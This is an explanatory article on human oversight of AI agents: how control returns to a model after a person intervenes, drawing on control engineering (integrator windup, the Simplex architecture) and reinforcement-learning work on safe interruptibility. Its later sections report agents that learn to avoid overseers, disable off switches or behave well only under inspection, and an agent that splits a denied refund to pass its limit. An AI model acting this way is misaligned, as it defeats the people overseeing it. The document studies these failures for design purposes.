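# Exception-based human control of AI systems: what happens when control returns to the model

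## What exception-based control is and what happens when control returns

Under exception-based control, an AI system acts on its own by default and a person steps in only when the system reaches a set boundary. For example, a coding assistant might edit files freely but stop before wiping a database, and a driverless taxi might call a remote operator when it cannot find a way past a blocked road. The boundary is the rule, threshold or judgement that determines when the system may not continue on its own. An intervention is anything a person does to the running system, from a one-word approval to taking the wheel. The handback is the moment the AI system resumes acting after an intervention.

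Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), trace the idea to early management writers. One of them, Frederick Taylor, wanted managers in 1911 to read only summaries in which an assistant had already pointed out the unusually good and unusually bad results. In the 1970s engineers applied this "management by exception" to machines. Automation ran the process, and a computer did the assistant's job of flagging what the supervisor should look at.

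One of those engineers, Thomas Sheridan, drew up a ten-level scale of automation that people still use. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At level 7 it acts and then informs the supervisor, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the supervisor. An exception-based system moves along this scale. Inside the boundary it runs at level 7 or higher. At the boundary it drops to level 5, or to level 1 if the person does the job by hand. Dekker and Woods object that the scale doesn't help the supervisor decide when to step in or back off.

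### Three arrangements

An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, for example to run a command, open a web page or send a message. A person can approve every action, step in only at exceptions, or not supervise the agent at all.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes three settings for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks the ones that look dangerous. In bypassPermissions mode, commands run immediately, apart from a short list of exceptions and anything the user has expressly forbidden.

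One argument against having a person approve every action is that there are too many to review. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she reviews each one properly, she is back to making every decision individually and might as well answer the mail herself. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* makes the same point about its users, who can't start a large task and walk away if they are prompted at every step.

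The other part is habit. People who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic grants, and the company has a product to defend. Its experiment with paid testers addresses the question more directly. It seems more telling that, according to the same article, 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off, so for many users the realistic alternative to exception-based control is no supervision.

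The 2026 Singapore Consensus takes the same view. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. The tenth, human oversight, is based on the premise that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. People should instead make structured decisions at defined points, and make more of them where an action is risky, sensitive or hard to undo. Approval requirements may loosen as an agent proves reliable. Under the eighth principle, interruptibility, operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and the agent must have no means of tampering with the controls.

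The contributors also compared products from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and the software company LangChain, and found that in all of them the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person structured information, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. This shared principle reflects agreement about good practice, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works. Its only condition for resuming is the decision, and it doesn't specify what the model must know when it resumes or what it may then do.

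The long-standing worry about exception-based control is that the person who steps in will be unprepared. In a 1983 paper that *The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the more advanced the automation, the more depends on its human operator, and that an operator without the skill to judge the process would be useless when they had to take over.

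Dekker and Woods observed this problem when they showed four air traffic controllers, a dispatcher and a pilot a mock radar picture of a future system in which aircraft choose their own routes. In the scenario, one aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it had started a climb. The group considered taking control of all incoming traffic, which one participant called "a mad scramble", or of only the nearest aircraft, which would have mixed two kinds of control in the same airspace. They also considered a general warning, but nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end they left the pilots to handle it. Early intervention was hard to justify, and late intervention left no time. Dekker and Woods argue that an automatic alarm doesn't remove this dilemma, because whoever sets its threshold must still choose between firing too early and too late. The exercise was an untimed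 discussion of still pictures among six people, so it cannot show how often this happens. But Barshi, writing on aviation decades later, still describes a struggle to get the supervisor into the loop in time.

How much of this carries over to AI agents depends on whether the situation keeps changing while the person decides. Traffic keeps moving, but a payment on hold can mostly wait, so the person can take an hour to read the file. This removes the time pressure, but the person still hasn't seen the forty steps that led to the request.

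### The loop

Suppose a customer-service agent at an online shop can look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. It may refund up to 500 dollars on its own but must ask a supervisor for anything above that. A customer writes that a desk arrived broken and asks for the 640 dollars it cost.

The agent acts first. The model reads the message, proposes a call to the order-lookup tool, reads the result and picks the next call. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats this cycle as the core of any agent. The model only proposes calls, and the harness, the ordinary software around it, runs them, enforces permissions and stores the state of the run.

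Now the model proposes a refund of 640 dollars, and the harness checks the call against the boundary before it reaches the payment service. A fixed amount is the simplest kind of boundary. Baum and colleagues list others: the model's uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes, and drift that shows only across many actions. Drift matters here because a fixed amount is a crude stand-in for what the shop cares about. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is something unusual in the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the process is not handling it well. The 500-dollar limit detects only unusual amounts, so it stops a justified refund of 640 dollars but allows a hundred mistaken refunds of 490 dollars.

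The check can have several layers, and a person need not be the first. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules cover some actions, reading and ordinary file edits are allowed, and an automated reviewer checks most of the rest. If the reviewer blocks an action, the model receives a reason, often just the name of a rule. The model then usually finds a safer way or asks the user, and after repeated blocks the software goes back to prompting the user. The shop could likewise have a second model read each large claim and send only the doubtful ones to the supervisor. Many exceptions would then involve no person, and the first model would resume after a refusal from the second.

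After the check, the harness either pauses or blocks the call. In a pause, it saves a checkpoint (a copy of the run's state from which it can continue later) and waits, perhaps for a minute or over a weekend, so circumstances may change before the run resumes. In a block, it sends the model a denial, a message refusing the call, and the loop continues at once, returning control to the model.

If a person is involved, they intervene next. At the handback, the harness adds the outcome to the model's input and calls the model again. The model has no information about the interval beyond what is in that input and what it looks up afterwards. Finally, the harness records in the intervention log what triggered the intervention, who acted, what they decided and how the system resumed.

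### What a person can do, and who holds control

The word "intervention" covers acts that differ a good deal in how much they take away from the model.

| Intervention | In the refund case | Does control leave the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The supervisor lets the 640 dollars go through | No. The model's own action runs, and the model picks the next one |
| Refuse | She turns the refund down | No. The model picks what to do instead |
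| Edit | She changes 640 to 600 | For one action only |
| Answer a question | She tells the agent whether the warranty covers the desk | No. Only the model's information changes |
| Take over | She phones the customer and pays the refund herself | Yes, until she hands back |
| Stop | She ends the run | Yes, and it returns only if someone restarts the run |

A refusal leaves the model in charge of everything that follows, even though it looks like the firmest use of authority in the table. In a takeover, by contrast, the person may agree with the model entirely, but her actions change the facts and don't appear in the model's history unless someone adds them. Undoing an action has the same effect. Amazon's term "return of control" can mislead because it means that control passes to the human operator, who changes the details of a proposed action or adds context before it runs, which the table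 classes as an edit.

### What must be right at the handback

Suppose the supervisor sees that a colleague gave this customer a 40-dollar credit by phone last week, so she changes the refund to 600 dollars, approves it and returns the case to the agent. Four things now have to be right.

The model needs accurate information about the situation. Its history ends with its own proposal to pay 640 dollars. If the harness reports only "approved", the model will probably write to the customer that 640 dollars is on the way. If the supervisor had paid the money herself, the history might show no refund.

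The model's permissions have to be right too. The supervisor approved one 600-dollar payment on one order, but the agent's own limit is still 500 dollars. Claude Code's reviewer applies a similarly narrow rule. According to Anthropic, a user's approval in conversation must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it covers one action unless the user grants standing approval.

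The model then has to choose its next step. After an approval, it can simply tell the customer and close the case. A refusal is harder to act on because "no" could mean not this amount, not this customer, or not until someone has seen a photograph of the desk. If the refusal comes without a reason, the model has to guess.

The log has to show both the amount the agent proposed and the amount the supervisor approved. If it holds only the 600 dollars, the next supervisor who opens the case without knowing its history has no way to find the agent's mistake about the credit.

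When one of these goes wrong, the failure usually takes one of six forms:

- Stale state: the model carries on from its picture of the case before the pause and promises the customer 640 dollars.
- Repeated side effects: the run restarts from a point before the payment, and the customer gets the money twice. (A side effect is a change that a tool call makes in the outside world.)
- An approval used twice or stretched too far: the yes to this refund also lets through the next large one.
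- A denial answered by another route to the same end: after a refusal of 640 dollars the agent issues two refunds of 320, each under its limit.
- A wrong human answer taken as settled: the supervisor misreads the warranty, and the agent builds the rest of the case on her mistake.
- Repeated switching back and forth: the case bounces between agent and supervisor, and neither holds it long enough to finish it.

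## Theory: switching an automatic controller back on

Control engineers design devices that hold a boiler at a set temperature or a car at a set speed, and they have dealt for decades with returning control from a person to a machine. According to the textbook chapter *Implementation*, practically all such controllers have a manual mode, in which an operator sets the output directly, and an automatic mode. Engineers therefore had to work out how to keep a controller's memory correct while the operator is in control, and how to tell when the controller can safely take over again.

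### Integrator windup

A proportional-integral (PI) controller computes its output from the error, which is the gap between the target and the measured value:

output = K × error + I

K is a fixed number called the gain. I is the integral term, a running total of past error that grows by k × error every second, where k is the integral gain. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4% of the controllers were of this type.

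The controller needs the integral term because the gain alone leaves a permanent error. Suppose a heater needs 40 percent power to keep a tank at its target temperature. At zero error, K × error is zero, so with the gain alone the tank would settle below the target. The integral term adds up the error, and this total keeps growing as long as the tank is too cold. Åström and Murray show that if a PI controller settles at all, it settles with zero error, since otherwise the total would still be changing.

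That argument only works if the controller's output reaches the heater. Suppose the gain is 2, the integral gain is 0.1 per second, the tank is 5 degrees too cold and the integral term is 30. The output is then 2 × 5 + 30 = 40 percent. An operator switches to manual and holds the heater at 40 percent for 60 seconds, during which the tank stays 5 degrees too cold. The controller keeps adding 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the integral term every second for an error it cannot correct, so the term climbs from 30 to 60. When the operator switches back to automatic, the output jumps to 2 × 5 + 60 = 70 percent, although neither the tank's temperature nor the target has changed.

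Engineers call this integrator windup. It also happens without an operator, whenever a device reaches its physical limit. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a hill so steep that the car slows down even with the throttle fully open. About 20 seconds later the car is back at its target speed, but the integral term has grown so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots and takes another 15 seconds to settle.

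### Tracking and bumpless transfer

The remedy is to correct the integral term while the operator is in control, so that the controller's output matches the operator's at the moment of switching. This is called bumpless transfer. If the operator's output is 40 and the gain contributes 10, the integral term has to be 40 − 10 = 30. Working backwards from the output to the integral term is called back-calculation, or tracking. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes it as an automatic function of the company's industrial controllers.

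Freezing the integral term at 30 would have worked here too, but only because the operator didn't change anything. Suppose she had raised the heater to 55 percent and the error had fallen to 2. A frozen controller would then drop the heater to 2 × 2 + 30 = 34 percent when it was switched back on. Tracking sets the integral term to 51, so the heater stays at 55. The controller therefore has to keep updating its memory to match what the person does during an intervention, rather than freeze it.

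Many controllers track gradually. They feed the difference between the actual output and their own computed output back into the integral term, at a rate the designer chooses. Åström and Murray note that this is exact only if the error is zero, because otherwise the error keeps adding to the integral term. In the tank example, with the correction rate of 2 per second from their cruise-control simulation, the integral term settles at 30.25 and the jump is 0.25 instead of 30. A slower correction leaves a much larger jump. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a common rule of thumb that sets the correction time to K divided by k, which is 20 seconds here and would leave a jump of about 9.5 after a minute of manual control. The paper also warns against correcting too fast, but that warning concerns a controller that has hit a physical limit while still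 in charge. In manual mode the controller has no effect on the process, so fast tracking does little harm.

Tracking can also run in the other direction. In one design in *Implementation*, the operator's manual control follows the automatic output, so an operator who takes over starts from the current setting rather than from wherever she last left the dial.

Some controllers keep an estimate of the whole state of the process, computed from measurements and their own commands. If the heater is at its limit and delivers less than the controller commanded, an estimate based on the command will be wrong. Åström and Murray instead base the estimate on the input the process actually received, and they apply the same method to manual control.

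According to *Implementation*, engineers took quite a while to appreciate anti-windup in computer-based controllers, partly because some useful features of older hardware were by-products that nobody had documented well.

A bumpless return may still be a mistake. In the tank example, the controller resumes at 40 percent and, with the tank still 5 degrees too cold, starts raising the power by 0.5 percentage points every second. If the tank stayed cold, the heater would reach 70 percent a minute later. Perhaps the operator held it at 40 because a cable was overheating. The integral term has been set to match her power setting, but it doesn't include her reason for choosing it.

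### The Simplex architecture

It is harder to decide whether a controller should get control back when nobody can prove it safe, as with most learned controllers. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture allows such a controller to run by pairing it with a simple one. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Foo summarises the reasoning in slides on Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*: a system's reliability comes more from a simple core component that secures its critical functions than from variety among its components.

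The architecture has three parts. The advanced controller performs well but has no guarantees. The baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module checks each command from the advanced controller before it takes effect, and switches to the baseline controller if the command would lead to a state the baseline controller can't handle.

The states a baseline controller can handle form its recoverable region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small rover among obstacles, whose baseline controller first brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, that is 0.2 metres. The paper adds a safety distance of 0.2 metres and one centimetre for the gaps between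 sensors, so a rover at full speed is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The decision module simulates each command for one step of a tenth of a second before running it. If the command would take the rover outside the region, the baseline controller acts instead.

None of this requires knowing how the advanced controller works. The approach also partly answers the dilemma of early and late intervention that Dekker and Woods described, because engineers can calculate the edge of the recoverable region, which marks the last point at which stepping in still works. Often they can prove only a region smaller than the true one, so the switch comes earlier than necessary.

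### Giving control back

Sha's original design had no rule for switching the advanced controller back on. As Phan and colleagues point out, once that controller had proposed an unrecoverable command, it stayed off until a person re-enabled it. The system remained safe but might never finish its task.

Phan and colleagues added reverse switching, an automatic return to the advanced controller. For such a return to be safe and to last, several conditions have to hold:

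- The advanced controller's next command must keep the system inside the recoverable region.
- The system must be well inside the region, or have had time to settle, so that control doesn't switch away again at once.
- The decision module must go on checking every command after the return.
- The returning controller's memory must match what happened in its absence, which is the job of tracking.

Suppose there were no margin, and the rover switched to the baseline controller and back to the advanced one at the same distance of 0.41 metres. The baseline controller would steer it out to 0.42, the advanced controller would take over and drive it back to 0.40, and the two could alternate several times a second, which engineers call chattering. The switching itself can also be dangerous, since a system that switches between two controllers can become unstable even if each controller is stable alone.

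One fix is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for leaving and returning. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works this way. At full speed, the rover's advanced controller loses control when the nearest obstacle is 0.41 metres away, and it regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover covers the extra 0.4 metres in five steps at top speed, so the advanced controller has at least four more steps before it could lose control again. Some robot-learning systems use similar pairs of thresholds to decide when a human teacher takes control and when the teacher hands it back.

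Phan and colleagues also tried a version in which the decision module simulates the advanced controller for a number of steps and returns control only if no step would trigger a switch. They found that the results depended little on the exact margin or number of steps.

The other solution is a minimum waiting time, which engineers call a dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a sidewalk delivery robot that uses one. The advanced controller may act only if the predicted next state lies in the safe region and a fixed time has passed since the baseline controller took over. Each switch can disturb the system a little, and the wait gives the baseline controller time to damp the disturbance before the next switch.

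According to Phan and colleagues, the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety. This follows from the third condition. If the advanced controller comes back too soon, the decision module catches its next bad command and switches again. A poor return rule therefore wastes time and causes extra switching, but the rover doesn't crash. The claim holds only if the check is correct.

### Retraining before the return

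A return rule based only on the system's state has a gap, because the controller that made the mistake comes back unchanged. The Neural Simplex Architecture addresses this by continuing to train its advanced controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller is in control. At each step the network proposes a command, and the software simulates its effect without executing it. The software then gives the command a large penalty if the result would have been unrecoverable, and updates the network.

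Phan and colleagues considered training the network to copy the baseline controller instead, but a copy of a cautious controller would be cautious too. A separate pendulum-balancing experiment gives another reason to train on the network's own bad proposals. They replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained some controllers on the replacements. Those controllers proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers penalized for their own bad commands never did.

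For the rover, the full system ran from 10,000 random starting points. The baseline controller stepped in during 456 runs and drove for 70,974 steps in all, each of which gave the network one update. In tests of the network without any protection on 1,000 starting points, retraining reduced the number of runs that would have triggered a switch from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training with 3 million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover met in operation.

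The network improved gradually over hundreds of returns of control, not all at once, and the decision module kept the rover safe in the meantime. Each affected run supplied about 156 updates on average, whereas 20,000 updates had reduced the number of runs that triggered a switch only from 100 to 79. Improvement was faster in the second test, on a simulated artificial pancreas. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the controller, which triggered switches in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Both tests were simulations, in which the software could compute what a command would have done even though it was never carried out.

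### Runtime assurance in 2025 and 2026

Simplex belongs to a family of methods called runtime assurance, which check an unproven controller while it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two alternatives that don't hand over control completely. A safety filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible to make it safe, much as the supervisor in the refund case edits 640 dollars to 600. But near the edge of the safe region, the filter can turn on and off rapidly, which wears out motors. Blending mixes the commands of both controllers and shifts the weights gradually. This avoids an abrupt switch, but a mix of two sensible commands can be dangerous. If one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average drives straight at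 it.

Their own design keeps Simplex but drops the fixed waiting time. Before the robot runs, they compute recoverable regions for several baseline controllers and different path curvatures. While it runs, the decision module combines the regions that fit the stretch of path ahead. The advanced controller loses control when none of the baseline controllers could recover from the predicted state. It gets control back once the robot's error is inside a much smaller inner region, where they proved that the baseline controller reduces the error whatever the curvature. To prevent chattering, they shrink the inner region further by a fixed ratio.

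| System | Baseline controller | Advanced controller loses control when | It gets control back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover (Phan and colleagues) | Brakes, then moves off in a safe direction | The next step would leave too little room to stop | The nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away |
| Artificial pancreas (Phan and colleagues) | Turns the insulin pump off | After the next dose, blood sugar could fall below 4 mmol/L even with the pump off | A simulation of the next 10 time units shows no such dose |
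| Delivery robot (Jäger and colleagues, 2025) | Steers by a rule with a stability proof | The predicted next state is outside the safe region | The predicted next state is inside it and the waiting time has passed |
| Delivery robot (Jäger and colleagues, 2026) | Several versions of that steering rule | No version could recover from the predicted state | The error is inside the small inner region |

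The 2026 design ran on a physical robot that had to stay within one metre of its path, and the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average. In a simulation with the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead was enough. Jäger and colleagues then needed a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the module had to predict when the robot's behaviour departed from those equations. So even here, testing has to cover the difference between the robot and the model used in the proof.

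The proofs are also specific to one machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the method to systems with deep-learning components, notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use case.

### What carries over to a language-model agent

The lesson from tracking applies most directly to AI agents. In the refund case, the harness should add the actual payment of 600 dollars to the agent's history, just as Åström and Murray base the estimate on the command that reached the heater. Leaving the history unchanged during the pause is equivalent to freezing the integral term, and it leaves the agent with out-of-date information whenever the person has changed something.

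Back-calculation itself doesn't carry over to AI agents, though. A PI controller has one unknown, and the operator's output determines it. A supervisor's payment of 600 dollars could have many explanations: an earlier credit, a partial refund policy, a typing error. The agent can't tell from the payment alone which is true, and its next step may depend on the answer. The supervisor has to give the reason, or at least put it where the agent will look.

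It also makes sense to set a stricter condition for an agent to regain control than to keep it. Suppose the shop withdraws the agent's authority to issue refunds when supervisors have overturned 3 of its last 20 proposals. If the agent regained it as soon as the count fell to 2, authority would switch back and forth every few cases. The shop could instead require supervisors to accept 20 proposals in a row. It should count cases rather than hours. A dwell time helps a robot because the baseline controller steadies it in the meantime, but while an agent is paused, nothing does the same for its case, and the information about the case gets older.

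Those 20 proposals resemble the rover's learning phase, in which the network proposes commands and something else acts. But the rover's software could simulate what each unexecuted command would have done, whereas nobody has a simulator that reliably shows how a customer would have reacted to an email the agent didn't send. Unlike the rover's network, a language model doesn't normally learn during a run, so the main change between an intervention and the return of control is the text in its input.

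Nobody has a verified recoverable region for an agent with an email account or a command line. To calculate one, engineers need a numerical description of the state, equations for how the state changes, a definition of the unsafe states, and a baseline controller that they can prove avoids them. They have none of these for such an agent. Stopping, the obvious candidate for a baseline, is not always safe, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse condition than if it had finished or never begun. The artificial pancreas has a similar difficulty, since turning off the pump can't remove insulin that is already in the body. It protects the patient by checking each dose in advance against a model of the patient, but an agent's harness has no comparable model of a customer or a company.

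In the original Simplex design, engineers have to trust both the baseline controller and the decision module. In the Black-Box Simplex Architecture of Mehmood and colleagues (2021), neither controller needs verification, because the decision module checks each planned sequence of commands and stores a safe one to fall back on. An AI agent could also submit a plan of several steps for checking, but the check would still require a reliable way to predict what the steps would do.

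The return rule matters more for an agent than for the rover. Phan and colleagues could say that the choice of rule doesn't affect safety because a verified check stood behind it. The check behind an agent is either a fixed limit, such as the shop's 500 dollars, or an automated reviewer, which is a model and can be wrong. If the check misses a harmful action, there may be nothing else to stop that action. An agent that gets its full permissions back too early can therefore do damage that the rover's decision module would have prevented, so the shop has good reason to return them in stages.

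A coding agent that works on a copy of a project comes closest to having a recoverable region. As long as it changes only the copy, a person can discard the copy and start again from a saved version. Once it publishes a package, sends a message or changes a live database, discarding the copy no longer undoes everything it did.

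## Theory and robot experiments: what a learning system takes from being overridden

The rover in the previous section improved because Phan and colleagues chose to penalize its network for each command that caused an override. A system that keeps learning while people override it will learn something from the overrides even if nobody has chosen what. It may learn to do the task better, but it may also learn to avoid the places where people intervene, or to disable their means of intervening.

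The theory of this problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program's current rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going out and carrying boxes in. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so it gets no reward. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers think the outdoor work matters more. The person only wanted to get the robot out of the rain, but the interruptions changed the task.

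Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers got the reward right. An interruption then tells the robot nothing about the task, and the robot should learn nothing from it. Their solution is to treat the interruption as a change in the agent's own behaviour and not as an event in the world. When an operator presses the button, the agent switches for a while to an interruption policy, such as standing still:

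chance of an action = θ × I × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

I is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ caps the chance that the interruption takes effect. The cap is necessary because an agent that people always stop at the same spot can never find out what lies beyond it. The button must therefore sometimes fail, but θ rises towards 1 as the agent learns. In one schedule the paper proposes, θ at step t is 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c at 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. The paper leaves open whether θ could rise faster.

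The definition of safe interruptibility compares two rewards, both calculated as if nobody will ever interrupt the agent again. One is the reward the agent would collect from then on under its own policy, and the other is the reward the best possible policy would collect from the same point, after the same history of actions and interruptions. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap between them shrinks to zero as it learns, for any interruption rule and any interruption policy, given a suitable schedule for θ. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. The definition does not cover whether the agent stops when someone presses the button, which the designers settle by building the interruption into its software.

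An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it again also won't prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is shut down at 2 a.m. every night and should bring its work to a safe stopping point first. They suspect that getting an agent to prepare in this way needs a completely different solution.

### Q-learning and Sarsa on the short route

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a short route that pays 10 or by a detour that pays 6. The short route passes a gate, where the agent can go on or turn back, and turning back pays 0. An overseer at the gate makes the agent turn back half the time. (The example leaves out random exploration and the usual discount on later rewards.)

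Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table with a value for each action in each situation. After every step they move the value of the action just taken a little towards a target:

Q-learning: target = reward + value of the best next action

Sarsa: target = reward + value of the next action actually taken

At the gate, both algorithms learn that going on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0. They differ one step earlier, when the agent chooses a route. Q-learning values the short route by the best action at the gate, which is to go on, so the route is worth 10 however often the overseer intervenes. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, which is worth 10 on the days it gets through and 0 on the days it has to turn back, so its value for the short route settles at 5. The detour is worth 6, so the Sarsa agent takes it and has learned to avoid the overseer,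 while the Q-learning agent keeps trying the short route.

Sarsa's detour earns more while the interruptions last, at 6 a trip against an average of 5 for Q-learning, but the same way of valuing routes could lead it to lock the overseer out. Suppose either agent could do this by giving up 1 unit of reward, which would make the short route worth 9. Sarsa would rank that option above the detour at 6 and the guarded route at 5. Q-learning would have no reason to choose it, because it already values the short route at 10.

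Q-learning's result depends on how the designers record the interruption. If the table has an entry for "turn back" and the software credits the forced move to that entry, the value of going on stays at 10. If the software instead records that the agent chose to go on and received 0, the value of going on falls to 5, and Q-learning takes the detour too. To avoid this, the software has to record the action that was carried out, even though the agent didn't choose it.

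Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets their definition if there are finitely many situations, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and it keeps trying every action in every situation. For Sarsa they construct a counterexample, in which the agent settles for a loop worth 1.8 when the best uninterrupted behaviour is worth 2, and the gap never closes. Their Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change. It uses the action the agent's own policy would have picked next, not the one the interruption forced on it. In the gate example that action is "go on", so the short route is worth 10 again.

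They also prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. This counters the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its reward, by showing that one that doesn't resist is possible in principle. Nobody could build this particular agent, since it would need unlimited computation.

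Deleting every run in which someone intervened can distort what a system learns. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two routes. One is worth 1/2. The other is worth 1/3 on average, because it sometimes leads to a good branch worth 2/3 and sometimes to a bad one. An overseer interrupts whenever the agent enters the bad branch, and the designers delete those runs. The remaining runs on the second route all reach the good branch, so that route appears to be worth 2/3. The agent then prefers the worse route and needs more interruptions than before. A shop that trained its refund agent only on cases no supervisor had touched would risk the same distortion.

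### Which algorithms work around an overseer

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to more algorithms and more kinds of interference. It adds a function to the standard model of reinforcement learning that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the situation and the agent's policy. The function can represent an overseer, a safety filter, a broken motor or an agent that has damaged itself.

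An agent can avoid such changes in two ways. It can steer towards situations where they are rarer, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Or it can change its own policy so that the overseer has less reason to step in, for example by looking harmless under inspection. Langlois and Everitt show that the algorithm's objective determines which of these it has an incentive to do:

- Q-learning has neither incentive, and solves the task as if every action it chose took effect.
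- Virtual Sarsa, which like Safe Sarsa looks ahead with the agent's own choice of next action, has neither incentive.
- Empirical Sarsa, which looks ahead with the action carried out, has an incentive to steer towards less supervised situations, but not to change its policy at the current step.
- Methods that directly search for the policy with the highest total reward have both incentives. One example is evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and move towards those that score best.

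The experiment used a small simulated world. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and a random event reverses its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy and, if the agent would exploit the flaw in simulation, aborts the run with a penalty of 3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

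| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| An honest agent, for comparison | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

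The agent that earns the most reward behaves well when the supervisor is checking and cheats otherwise. Q-learning earns the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it is preferable because the supervisor overrides it every time, which makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

This indifference can also make an agent ignore damage it does to itself. In one further test, the agent could disable an off switch. In another, it could drink whisky that pays a small reward and then makes its later moves partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each algorithm either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them, whether they come from a legitimate overseer or from the agent's own self-inflicted damage. The designer can make the distinction by recording the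 two differently. If the software logs the move the agent intended after drinking, and treats the random change as part of the environment, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

The theory is less reassuring about language models. Developers who train them with rewards mostly use policy-gradient methods, which push the model directly towards whatever earned more reward. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether safe interruptibility is easy to achieve for some algorithms, including an early one of this kind. Suppose a developer trained the refund agent from the first section on the shop's records and rewarded it for closing cases. A refused 640-dollar refund leaves a case open, while two 320-dollar refunds close it, so training would reinforce splitting refunds in the agent's next version.

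### Learning from takeovers

In robotics the aim is usually the opposite. An engineer wants the robot to learn from the person who takes over, because the takeover shows what the robot should have done. The simplest way to teach by example is behavioural cloning, in which the robot copies recorded human actions. It tends to fail when a small error puts the robot in a situation the examples don't cover, where it makes larger errors.

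An older algorithm, DAgger, deals with this by letting the learner act during training while a human supplies the correct action at each step. In its usual form, a weighted coin toss decides at each moment whether the human's action or the learner's takes effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, object that this spoils the lesson. A driver whose steering only sometimes works perceives it as lag and starts to steer differently, so the recorded actions are no longer those of a good driver. Their remedy is to give the human full control for a stretch:

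1. The learner drives until the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation and takes over.
2. The human steers back to safety. At each step the system records what the learner's sensors measured and what the human did.
3. The human presses a button to return control, and the recording stops.
4. After a batch of drives, the developers add the new records to all the earlier ones and retrain the learner.

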